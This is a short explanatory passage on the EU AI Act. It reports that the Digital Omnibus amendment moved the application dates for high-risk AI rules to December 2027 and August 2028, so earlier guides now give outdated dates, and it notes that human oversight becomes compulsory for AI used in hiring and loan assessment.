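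Older explanations of the Act now give the wrong dates for when the rules on *high-risk* systems, the ones with the heaviest duties, start to apply. An earlier ICTRecht overview gave 2 August 2026 for most of these systems and 2 August 2027 for those covered by EU product legislation, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Engelfriet's *The Annotated AI Act* came out nine months before the amendment, so the dates in that edition also need correcting. Human oversight becomes compulsory in December 2027 for employers who use AI to select job applicants and banks that use it to assess loans, as Computable's *Nederlanders voelen zich verantwoordelijk voor oncontroleerbare AI-fouten* (2026) notes.
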